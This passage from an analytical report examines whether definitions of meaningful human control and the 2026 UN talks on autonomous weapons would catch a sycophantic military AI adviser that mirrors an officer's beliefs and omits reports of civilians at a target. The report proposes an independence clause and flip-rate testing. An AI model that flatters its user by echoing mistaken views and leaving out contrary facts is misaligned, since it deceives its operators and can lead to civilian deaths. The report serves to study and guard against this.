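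Some later work seems to use "reasons" to mean motivating reasons. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as the degree to which a system follows its controllers' intentions or reasons, and says that designers can improve it by making the system respond seamlessly to those reasons. If the officer's current opinion counts as a reason, the mirroring adviser would score almost perfectly, and the honest adviser would score lower because its answer contradicts that opinion. A definition that ranks the mirroring adviser higher could not protect anyone from the officer's mistakes.

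The original theory refers to facts as well as mental states. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the word "tracking" from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that people know something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. They apply his idea to a military system that checks whether children are at a target. The system must report children if, and only if, they are there.

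The mirroring adviser always fails half of this test. If the officer believes the building is clear, the adviser would report that it is empty even with a family inside, and if the officer suspects a family is there, it would report a family even in an empty building. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require "dual-tracking", in which the system follows both the facts and people's moral reasons, so the mirroring adviser is not under meaningful human control by their definition.

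A third possibility is that the system should track the facts the operator would want it to consider. Kozlovski gives the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who hopes to be home in time for a football match. The passenger would not want the car to take sharp turns at high speed, even if they never said so. Similarly, the officer wants to strike the building but presumably does not want to kill a family. The mirroring adviser puts the officer's current opinion ahead of something the officer cares about more. So even someone who thinks control means that a machine does what its operator wants should prefer the honest adviser.

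This reading works less well if the officer does not care about civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he knows cannot comply with the law. They conclude that the weapon meets the tracking condition, because it responds to the features of the environment that the commander wants it to. By the same logic, an officer who chose a mirroring adviser to avoid hearing about civilians would be in meaningful control.

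That conclusion about blame is sensible, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct. But the conclusion does not make the family any safer. To protect them, the adviser has to respond to legally relevant facts, whether or not this officer wants to hear them. The theory allows for this, since the relevant reasons can be those of legislators or policymakers as well as operators.

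Tracking the facts has a drawback too. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* reports the objection that facts are the same for everyone, so responding to them does not put a machine under any particular person's control. This is a problem if tracking is meant to show who is responsible, but tracing can do that instead. When the aim is to catch errors, it helps that the family's presence counts as much for the lawyer as for the officer.

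Kozlovski mainly argues that reasons do not always favour a single choice. Two reasonable commanders might know exactly how many people were near a target and still disagree about whether the military advantage justified the risk. An adviser could then properly adapt its recommendation, but not its count of the people, to the commander's judgement.

### Understanding and shaping outcomes

In *The End of the Loop*, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the US Defense Department should stop talking about loops and require meaningful human control wherever it uses AI to develop, select or engage targets. Under the proposed definition, which would cover advisers directly, control is generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes".

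People can exercise meaningful human control by designing and testing a system, by operating it or by supervising it. Less involvement at one stage requires more at another. DiNapoli compares this to a father approaching a road with his own child and a neighbour's. He trusts his own child to stop because he has spent years teaching her, but he may need to grab the other child's hand.

One of DiNapoli's examples is close to the officer's case. An intelligence analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. She has some control over the list because she words the prompt carefully. But he considers her control an illusion if the platform's developer does not understand how it generates the list.

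The mirroring adviser's output is too easy to shape. An officer who knows that it mirrors understands it completely and can get any answer by stating a different opinion. The adviser passes if "outcomes" means its answers, but fails if the word means the results of the strike, because the officer does not understand that a family will die. The second meaning fits DiNapoli's argument better, because he wants the department to assess people and machines together as a single "hybrid" system. It would be safer to make that meaning explicit in the definition.

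### Results

| Requirement | Rifle | Honest adviser | Mirroring adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36: predictable technology | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Transparent technology | Passes | Passes | Fails if users do not know that it mirrors |
| Accurate information | Passes | Passes if the files are right | Fails only when the officer is wrong |
| Timely judgement and accountability | Passes | Passes | Passes |
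| Horowitz and Scharre: conscious decision | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Enough information to ensure lawfulness | Passes | Passes | Fails if the officer has no other source |
| Testing and training | Passes | Passes | Fails if testers vary the officer's opinion |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking, if reasons are the officer's beliefs | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Tracking, if reasons are facts | Passes | Passes | Fails |
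| Tracking, if reasons are facts the officer would want to count | Passes | Passes | Fails, unless the officer does not care |
| Tracing | Passes | Passes | Fails if nobody knows that it mirrors |
| DiNapoli: understanding and shaping the answer | Passes | Passes | Passes if the officer knows that it mirrors |
| Understanding and shaping the strike | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The mirroring adviser can fail at least one requirement in every definition, but usually only on one reading of that requirement or under certain conditions. It never fails a requirement about time, conscious choice or accountability.

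The purposes of human control help to explain this. In a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) say that human control should act as a fail-safe against breaches of the law, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. Mirroring mainly damages the fail-safe. A human still decides on the strike and can answer for it, so a definition concerned only with accountability and moral agency would miss the problem.

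### Is the concept too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that meaningful human control could become an "empty platitude" without a clear definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that states agree humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but even supporters of meaningful human control still disagree about what it requires.

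Article 36 replies that critics pay too much attention to the adjective "meaningful". "Appropriate" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until someone spelled out what it involved, and the group offers its four elements as a start. DiNapoli goes further and defends the vagueness, arguing that states can work out what such terms mean as they apply them. The law of armed conflict already requires "all feasible precautions" without listing them, and civil courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done.

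This defence works for clear cases, such as the person who presses a button whenever a bulb lights up, but it is weaker for mirroring. People can refine a vague standard through experience only if they can see what went wrong. With mirroring, an investigator may find that an officer consulted an adviser, received a clear answer and acted on it. Unless someone asks the adviser the same question again while stating the opposite opinion, the failure may look like ordinary bad intelligence. A definition therefore needs to mention mirroring if people are to look for it.

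### Control by the organisation

Other critics think that definitions of control focus too much on the person who approves the strike. Bode argues that putting a human at the end of a process creates only the appearance of meaningful control. She describes "life-cycle" approaches, which look for human control at every stage of a system's life, from research and development to evaluation and retirement.

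DiNapoli gives an example of what can go wrong when investigators look only at the last person involved. In August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made their errors more likely.

An officer misled by a mirroring adviser is in a similar position. The officer did not train the model or decide which documents it could read, and would struggle to notice the mirroring during an operation. The armed force could have measured the flip rate beforehand or assigned someone else to verify the target. These critics are therefore right about where most of the remedies lie.

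Having procedures does not guarantee that an organisation is in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that NATO's targeting procedures could keep autonomous weapons under human control even if nobody approved each attack. They agree that control does not require a person to be close to the attack, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. Before using such a weapon, a commander would have to consider, among other things, its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A rule requiring commanders to assess all this does not make them able to do it. For an advisory system, commanders would also have to consider the flip rate.

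The organisation's control also has to work in individual cases. Good testing might lower the flip rate, but it would not reveal that a family had moved in yesterday. Article 36 accepts that the relevant information may come from many people and machines, but insists that it come together at some point so that someone can make an informed judgement. That person could be a lawyer, rather than the commander, who finds the report and stops the strike.

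### An independence clause

None of these definitions explicitly requires advice to be independent of the person receiving it. An additional clause could do so:

*Where a person relies on a machine for information about a target, the machine's factual findings should be the same, given the same evidence, whatever that person believes.*

The opening condition limits the clause to machines that supply information. Without it, the clause would require all machines to be independent of their users, which would exclude rifles and most other tools, because they are supposed to do what their users want. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) support this kind of precision in *Stop Saying "AI"*, arguing that criticisms of one type of military AI often do not apply to another, and that debates should specify whether a system advises, recommends or acts.

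Ordinary instruments such as binoculars and radar already satisfy the clause, because what they show does not depend on what the user believes. A drone camera also satisfies it, even though an officer who is sure that a building is empty may point the camera only at the front door. This is a weakness, because the clause would not prevent officers from collecting one-sided evidence themselves.

The clause covers only factual findings, so an adviser could still adapt its recommendations to a commander's goals. New evidence from the officer, such as a patrol's report, could also change the answer, but the officer merely saying "I'm sure it's clear" should not.

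An adviser that always got the facts right would also be independent, because an officer's opinion does not change who is in a building. The clause is still useful alongside a requirement that the adviser track the facts, because testers can measure the flip rate, and so check for independence, without knowing the facts.

Any definition would also need to require accurate information, because an adviser that reported every building clear would satisfy the independence clause.

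The clause would also have to allow for chance variation in a model's answers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system's responses to the facts may only need to reach a reasonable threshold of reliability, which depends on the system's purpose. A threshold for independence could work the same way.

Human staff might not meet this standard, as the complaints about altered intelligence at US Central Command suggest. Expecting more of software may still be fair, because testers can give a model the same file twice with no memory of the first attempt, whereas an analyst would remember what the commander wanted to hear.

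## What states require when the machine only advises

Definitions of meaningful human control are not binding until governments adopt them. Governments have discussed human control for more than a decade at the UN talks on LAWS in Geneva, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW has 128 parties and deals with particular weapons in separate protocols, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so any party can block them. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted "elements of an instrument", points that a future agreement could contain.

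### Why advice falls outside the talks

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) keeps the core of the November 2024 definition, under which a LAWS can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". If an officer has to approve each target before the weapon fires, a human does intervene, so the system appears to fall outside the draft. This applies whether the officer rejects half of the machine's recommendations or approves every one within seconds, because the definition depends on whether a person acts, however strongly the machine influenced that person.

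Software with no weapon attached is even further from being an autonomous weapon. UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office, distinguishes autonomous weapons from AI in an "assistance role". Its example is a computer vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them. An assistant that answers an officer's question about a building also has an assistance role.

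The wording changed during 2026. Shortly before the experts adopted their final report in September, In den Bosch said for the record that the definition covers whatever a system "is capable of", regardless of its purpose or primary function, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The definition could therefore cover some systems that normally need approval to attack. Suppose software picks a target, waits for an officer to press a key and then launches a missile. If changing its settings would let it launch without the key press, it is capable of attacking alone, and a lawyer could argue that it is a LAWS even while officers are approving its attacks.

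But the final text excludes cases where the people who plan or carry out an attack decide the specific target and timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the official documents.

Several delegations had thought this kind of exclusion was too generous. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, records that Ireland called it a loophole, because a person's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates afterwards. New Zealand wanted states to read it narrowly. Bangladesh preferred the phrase "a group of specific targets" to "a specific group of targets", so that a person would have chosen every target and not just the group. In den Bosch kept "specific group" but recorded that it means a group that the personnel have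 determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. The definition still covers a system that chooses for itself within a broad category of targets.

These objections concerned how precisely and how recently a person must have chosen the target, not what the person knew about it.

The exclusion fits mirroring better than rubber-stamping. In rubber-stamping, software nominates a building that nobody had considered, and an officer approves the strike in a few seconds. A critic could reasonably object that the machine determined the target. In mirroring, the officer picks the building and asks an assistant to confirm that it is clear, and the assistant repeats the officer's own view. Here the officer undoubtedly chose the target and the time. The attack counts more clearly as a human decision when the machine follows its operator more closely.

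### The measures in the December draft

The draft does not cover advisory systems, but its measures are the most detailed account states have negotiated of what people need when they work with such machines. A future rule on advisory systems could borrow these measures, so it matters whether they would catch mirroring.

The central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", meant to ensure that the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons systems comply with international law. The word "meaningful" does not appear. A human must assess the legal obligations, particularly as they relate to the effects of the system identifying, selecting and engaging targets. States should also limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should ensure that people can deactivate the system in time and that it cannot significantly change its mission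 parameters without human intervention.

Apart from the legal assessment, these measures stop a machine from departing from its operators' plan, which a mirroring assistant never does. The legal assessment is more relevant, but the officer who makes it may rely on the assistant for the facts.

Testing and training are more promising. Under the draft, states should ensure that people understand a system's capabilities and limits, through testing that includes realistic simulations and through guidance and instruction for operators and the chain of command. A simulation could expose mirroring if the simulated officers stated their opinions, as real ones do. In a United Nations transcript, at least one delegation asked for the word "realistic" to be restored to a later draft, because such simulations inform the judgement that people have to make.

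The draft also calls for "understandable human-machine interfaces". Such an interface would have helped the Patriot crew in 2003, who had to interpret a symbol on a radar screen. But a chatbot already replies in plain language. The officer understands what "the building is clear" means, but that answer can still omit the report about the family.

The GGE on LAWS draft asks states to "implement measures to prevent and mitigate" automation bias as much as possible, but it doesn't name any measures. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement from a coalition of campaigners, called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control and argued for firmer legal wording in this part of the draft. An armed force would probably comply with the draft by training its operators to question what the machine tells them, but such training would not restore the warnings left out by an assistant that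 mirrors its operator.

The most useful provision may be the one that asks states to prevent and mitigate "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". The drafters probably wrote it for another purpose. The phrase usually refers to problems such as a classifier that makes more mistakes about some groups because its training data contained few images of them. Sycophancy also fits the wording, because it is unintended and comes partly from data sets of human ratings that favour agreement. An armed force could therefore measure flip rates under this provision, but it could also comply without knowing about the problem or measuring anything.

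### What survived in September

The December draft did not use the words predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that participants in an online consultation in January noticed the lack of wording on predictability. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a paragraph in the July draft that required the operation of LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

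This paragraph was among the most contested. When In den Bosch presented a revised draft on 3 September, he acknowledged that some delegations objected to these terms because IHL does not use them and states interpret them differently. He had tried to satisfy those delegations by adding clarifications, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session. The United Nations also recorded that another delegation had suggested a simpler approach, which would require a system to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement.

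The compromise failed. The experts adopted their report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, with an official date of 4 September. The Chair had proposed stopping the clock, however, and Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version removes the references to all four qualities. States including Russia and the United States had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions.

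Of the four words, predictability and explainability would have added little for advisory systems, because an adviser that mirrors its operator is predictable and can readily explain its answers. The loss of reliability matters more, because a reliable adviser has to give good answers in actual use, including when the officer is wrong. Traceability would have helped someone discover that an assistant's assessment came from the commander's own draft plan.

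Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development. This is a loss too, because models mostly become sycophantic during training, before any officer uses them.

Many provisions survived. 日本時事新聞 lists a responsible human chain of command, limits on targets, time and area, a way to stop the system where feasible, and a statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The report also keeps measures against automation bias and against bias in data and AI models. The measures on data and model bias fit sycophancy even better than the December wording did, because sycophancy is a bias of the model itself.

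The surviving text requires little of individual users, as one small change shows. An earlier version would have required states to ensure that people understood a system's use and effects. In den Bosch changed this so that states need only ensure that these "can be understood", because actual understanding is difficult to guarantee. The amended wording would not require anyone to run a flip-rate test, even though anyone who ran one could understand mirroring.

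States also dropped a measure that would have made good information less critical. Earlier drafts restricted LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, which excluded objects that are military only because of how they are used. The ICRC wanted the restriction back. Its example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and has returned to civilian use when the weapon strikes. Mirrored advice is most dangerous for targets like the bus because, unlike a tank, whether they are lawful targets may depend on who is using them that day.

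### Two more years

The report went to the treaty's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. By then, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties. On 29 October, a General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for such negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

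The majority in Geneva could not prevail because the conference needed consensus. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a new protocol within a year. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead.

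The experts will meet for ten days in each of the next two years and report in 2028. According to 日本時事新聞, their report will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the elements agreed in September. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could take a more pessimistic view.

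For advisory systems, whether an agreement is binding matters less than which systems it covers. The new mandate is to set out how international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems, and even a binding protocol that used the September definition would exclude an assistant that only advises. Unless states widen their scope, the talks will produce no rule on advice that mirrors the operator's views in 2028 either.

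### The United States

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, dated 25 January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if it finds potential targets and points them out to the operator. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a person must make any assessment it reserves for the operator.

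The directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons, but not semi-autonomous ones. A weapon therefore avoids the strictest scrutiny if a human selects its targets, and the directive has no test of whether the operator's information was independent. Because the directive governs weapon systems, it also does not clearly apply to a platform such as Maven, which helps people choose targets but does not fire at them.

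A strategy memorandum that Hegseth signed in January 2026 comes closer to the problem. It rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and it requires benchmarks for objectivity as a main criterion when the Pentagon buys AI. A model that agrees with a mistaken officer isn't giving a truthful response, and the flip rate would be a sensible benchmark of objectivity. But the memorandum is aimed at politics and does not mention agreement with the user. It also requires the Pentagon's AI contracts to include the phrase "any lawful use", which limits what suppliers can forbid.

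Supplier terms preserve human approval but do not cover the information on which it is based. The part of its February 2026 Pentagon agreement that OpenAI published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and from taking over other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same rules. These terms do not apply to an assistant that repeats an officer's opinion, because the officer still makes the decision.

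Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March American delegates at the UN rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Requiring "good faith human judgement" would not protect against a system that repeats an officer's own view, because an officer who believes its answer is acting in good faith. The word "care" is more useful, because it could mean that an officer should look for a second source before a strike. In September, both the Chair and Turkey used the phrase "control and human judgement", which applies "human" only to the judgement.

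### Russia, Turkey and China

Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with IHL, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on LAWS, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Under this approach, a state could test its advisory systems for independence or decide that one signature is enough.

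Turkey's position is more detailed. In a statement on the last day of the experts' session, published in a transcript by the United Nations, its delegate said Turkey could join the consensus on several conditions:

- The elements create no new legal obligations, and where they use the word "must", it refers only to obligations that a state already has. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks.
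- References to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL. They do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.
- The elements do not oblige states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.
- The work should not lead to a binding instrument.

The secrecy condition does not rule out testing advice, because testers can measure a flip rate without seeing the source code or training data, and a state could run the test itself without showing the results to anyone abroad.

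At the preparatory meeting where Russia spoke, China said it supported the continuous development of rules for new technologies and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China asks states to keep weapons under human control and ensure that people can suspend their use at any time. The paper discusses data mostly in terms of keeping it secure. Being able to suspend a weapon helps if it starts to behave unexpectedly, but it would not have helped the officer with the building, who had no reason to stop.

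### Britain and the Netherlands

British policy covers advice more directly. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence published principles for all its AI-enabled systems, including those that are not weapons. One requires that the relevant people understand these systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to make this possible. An officer who does not know that an assistant's answer depends on the officer's own opinion has not properly understood the output. The principles also require systems to be demonstrably reliable. A British official could therefore insist on a flip-rate test without any new policy, although the principles do not specifically require one.

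Britain has been more reserved in the UN talks. It welcomed the experts' report, stressed that further work should be based on international humanitarian law, and said it looked forward to a mandate that could win broad support.

In 2016 the Dutch government, following its advisers, accepted that people could exercise meaningful human control in a "wider loop" that extends beyond final approval to choosing targets, choosing weapons and estimating collateral damage. Staff now use decision-support systems for much of this work, so mirroring can affect the stages on which the Dutch approach relies. If people exercise control by planning an attack, that control depends partly on the quality of the information they use. The Netherlands has also promoted discussion of military AI outside the LAWS talks.

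### Agreements on military AI in general

That wider discussion began with REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea launched in The Hague in 2023. Its first declaration, the Call to Action, is one of the few international texts that acknowledge that AI can shape the decisions humans make. It commits participants to keeping humans responsible for those decisions, but that does not solve the problem in the example, where the officer was responsible throughout.

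The Blueprint for Action from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, goes further by mentioning decision-support systems in combat and stating that personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust what AI systems produce. This non-binding document on military AI thus included explainability and traceability two years before states removed them from the experts' report on weapons. Trust comes last in the list, and the order matters because personnel can trust an output too much, especially one that mirrors their own view. Trust is useful here only if personnel can first understand and trace the output.

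The Blueprint also asks for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The word "informing" extends human involvement to the advice leaders receive before they decide. But an analyst who consults a chatbot while preparing a briefing can still pass on an assessment that mirrors the analyst's own view, even though a human was involved.

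The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023 and endorsed by more than 50 states, gives more detail on training. It covers military AI in general. Under it, states should train people who "use or approve the use of" these systems to understand their capabilities and limits, make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. States should also test the systems throughout their life and keep the systems' data sources and design open to audit by the state's own personnel. A tendency to agree with the user is a limit that people who approve a system's use ought to know about, but each state can decide which limits to include in the training.

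The UN General Assembly has mainly asked states for their views. Its 2024 request concerned military AI in areas other than LAWS, which the Geneva talks do not cover. In 2025, its disarmament committee considered another draft resolution, on the possible risks of putting AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. Such resolutions do not bind states, and these two do not prescribe tests for AI advice.

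### Does any official rule name the problem?

None of these instruments mentions sycophancy or requires a machine's advice to be independent of the person receiving it. The clearest official warning is an article on the dangers of AI sycophancy in war that PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, published on 9 June 2026.

Liu reported that the article described models that cater to users' preferences and endorse obvious errors over facts. The article attributed this to training methods and user feedback, and argued that the models' output could distort assessments and ignore alternatives, confirming choices people had already made. It listed command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming as areas at risk, with strategic miscalculation and collateral damage among the possible consequences. It judged the danger far greater in military use than in daily life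 and called for action.

This account closely matches the mechanism found in experiments, and it appeared in the army's official paper even though the army has every reason to promote its own technology. But a newspaper article places no duty on officers and sets no test for buyers. It also doesn't show that any Chinese unit has changed how it uses AI, or that the army's leadership has adopted the author's view. An official military paper is unlikely to print a warning that the leadership finds unacceptable, so the article is reasonable evidence that people in the Chinese military know about the problem and can discuss it. An order, a training syllabus or a procurement standard would be much stronger evidence of a policy.

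China's military press has publicly warned about sycophancy, which undermines the excuse for leaving it out of official rules as an obscure academic concern. A state that raised the issue in Geneva could cite the article.

### The case for relying on existing law

A serious argument against writing a new rule on advice is that IHL already applies to every attack in an armed conflict, whatever technology people used to plan it. A commander who approves a strike after a false answer from an assistant has the same duties as one who approves it after a false briefing from an analyst. The LAWS definition excludes advisory systems from one draft instrument, but IHL still applies to attacks planned with them.

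A new rule would also need to define which advice it covers. Officers already rely on maps, spreadsheets, search engines and each other for advice, and most of GenAI.mil's users are doing office work. Without a definition of targeting advice, a treaty on AI advice would cover every email summary. Agreeing on that definition could be slow, since states have already spent more than a decade on the definition of a weapon.

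The United States argued before the Review Conference that states can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. This argument is stronger for language models than for missiles. The Pentagon replaced the model in Maven within months, while the Geneva experts will not report until 2028. If a protocol written now set a limit on flip rates, the limit might refer to a testing method that no one uses by the time the protocol takes effect.

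A special rule for AI might weaken the general rules. If a treaty required only AI to be independent, a commander might infer that he or she could rely on a human adviser who always agreed.

These are good reasons not to begin with a treaty, but they leave a practical problem. IHL places its duties on states and on the people who plan and decide attacks. If the software's answer mirrors an officer's own view, the officer may conscientiously try to carry out those duties and still not learn about the family. The ministry that buys the software could measure its flip rate beforehand, but IHL does not specifically require this.

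A procurement rule could fill that gap without creating new law of war. A defence ministry could set a maximum flip rate for factual answers and require suppliers to allow tests of it. The ministry could then repeat the tests whenever the model changes. The rule would be easy to update and would need neither an agreed definition of LAWS nor consent from Russia or the United States. States that want to leave legal duties to existing IHL can therefore still adopt a rule on independence as a standard for their own equipment.

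### The positions compared

| Position | Advisory influence | Automation bias | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGE final report, 2026 | Excludes cases where people choose the specific target and time | Asks for measures, without setting a test | Asks for measures against bias in data and models; states cut reliability and traceability |
| United States: Directive 3000.09 | Treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it only suggests targets and an operator selects them | Relies on training and clear interfaces | Requires realistic testing of weapons |
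| United States: 2026 AI strategy | Not addressed | Not addressed | Calls for objectivity benchmarks, aimed at ideology |
| Russia: September 2026 statement | Leaves forms of control to each state | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Turkey: September 2026 statement | Accepts no standard beyond existing IHL | Joins the GGE text on conditions | No duty to share code or training data |
| China: 2021 paper | Focuses on control over weapons | Not addressed | Focuses mainly on data security |
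| China: PLA Daily article, not a rule | Warns that AI may confirm choices already made | Warns about growing reliance on automated systems | Warns that models may distort facts to suit users |
| United Kingdom: 2022 principles | Cover all AI-enabled systems, including advisers | Indirectly, through understanding of outputs | Require understandable outputs and reliable systems |
| Netherlands: "wider loop" | Includes target selection and planning | Not specified in the concept | Matters implicitly, because control depends on planning |
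| REAIM documents | Recognise that AI can shape decisions | Indirectly, through understanding of outputs | Ask for outputs that personnel can trace and explain |
| Political Declaration | Covers military AI in general | Asks for training of users and approvers | Asks for testing and auditable data sources |
| General Assembly, 2024 resolution | Seeks views on military AI beyond LAWS | Sets no measure | Sets no standard |

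## The information on which the human decides

No state has written a rule on AI advice that agrees with its user, so an officer's duty to check the facts before an attack comes from existing international humanitarian law, mainly Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I.

### What Article 57 requires

The article begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. It then gives "those who plan or decide upon an attack" three more specific duties:

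- They must "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are "neither civilians nor civilian objects" and are lawful to attack.
- They must take "all feasible precautions" in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.
- They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

A later paragraph requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, so the duty to pay attention continues after the officer signs. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but most lawyers regard the duty to verify as customary law that binds every state. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) also cites the Pentagon's law of war manual.

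All this is required only as far as it is "feasible". A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A platoon under fire from a house may have seconds to look for civilians, while staff officers planning the first day of a war may have months.

The law judges an attacker's decision on the information available at the time, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the judges assessed his decision on the situation as it had appeared to him. Later courts also required the attacker's judgment to be reasonable. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying General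 Stanislav Galić for the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". Under this test, which lawyers call the reasonable-commander standard, an honest belief is not enough if a competent commander would have known better.

The legal case against an officer with a mirroring assistant depends heavily on what counts as "available" information. The report about the family was in the files, but the assistant left it out. A defence lawyer would argue that the report was available only to the software, and a prosecutor would reply that the officer could have opened it. When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that commanders must base their decisions on information "from all sources" reasonably available to them. This favours the prosecutor unless the officer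 had no time to look.

### Does a mirrored confirmation count as verification?

Verifying a belief means checking it in a way that could show it to be false. Telephoning an observation post does this, because the soldier there might report a child at the window. A mirroring assistant would have confirmed that the building was clear whether or not anyone was inside, so consulting it verifies nothing, however conscientious the officer was. The strike could still be lawful if the officer had other good grounds for the belief. If the assistant mirrors only some of the time, its answer is a weak check, as the earlier calculation with 1,000 targets showed.

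No court is known to have ruled on such a case. The best argument for the officer is that armed forces could not function if every user had to retest every tool. The officer used a tool that the ministry had bought, approved and trained people on, and nothing in its answer looked wrong.

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three people, gives this argument some support. American planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but the CIA had got its location wrong. Staff checked the target against several databases, none of which contained the embassy's current address. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew bore no responsibility, and that it would be inappropriate to blame senior leaders who had received wrong information from another agency. The United States nevertheless paid compensation to China and the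 victims, and the CIA dismissed an officer.

The planners in 1999 did not know that their databases shared a gap, but people can know in advance that an assistant tends to agree with its user. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that a key factor in whether a targeting decision was reasonable is what the commander knew or should have known. An officer who has learned that the assistant tends to confirm whatever its user believes therefore has a reason to check by other means, especially when its answer is welcome. Some of these checks are quick; opening the two most recent reports on the building might take a minute.

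The duty more plausibly depends on what the officer had been told and how much time there was. An officer who knows that the assistant tends to agree with its user, and who has hours to assess a building, should look at the reports or ask someone to observe it. Under fire, the same officer might reasonably act on the assistant's answer. A label warning that AI can make mistakes would not be enough to shift the blame to the officer, because it leaves out that the mistakes favour the user's opinion.

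This view could encourage armed forces to keep their officers ignorant. The "should have known" test reduces that incentive, at least for the people who choose and test the software. Researchers have published evidence of sycophancy for years, so a ministry that declined to test for it could hardly claim it was unaware of the risk.

Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if fast, machine-assisted approval becomes normal, lawyers may over time start to judge what is "reasonable" or "feasible" against that norm. An officer who accepted an assistant's confirmation without opening a single report would then seem as competent as any other commander.

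### Who is responsible

Several people could have prevented the strike on the family, and the law treats them differently. A state is responsible for what its forces do, including negligent failures to verify a target, but a person commits a war crime only with a guilty state of mind. The judges in the Galić case held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians but that negligence could not. An officer misled by an assistant will therefore rarely be guilty of a war crime, even if the state has broken the law.

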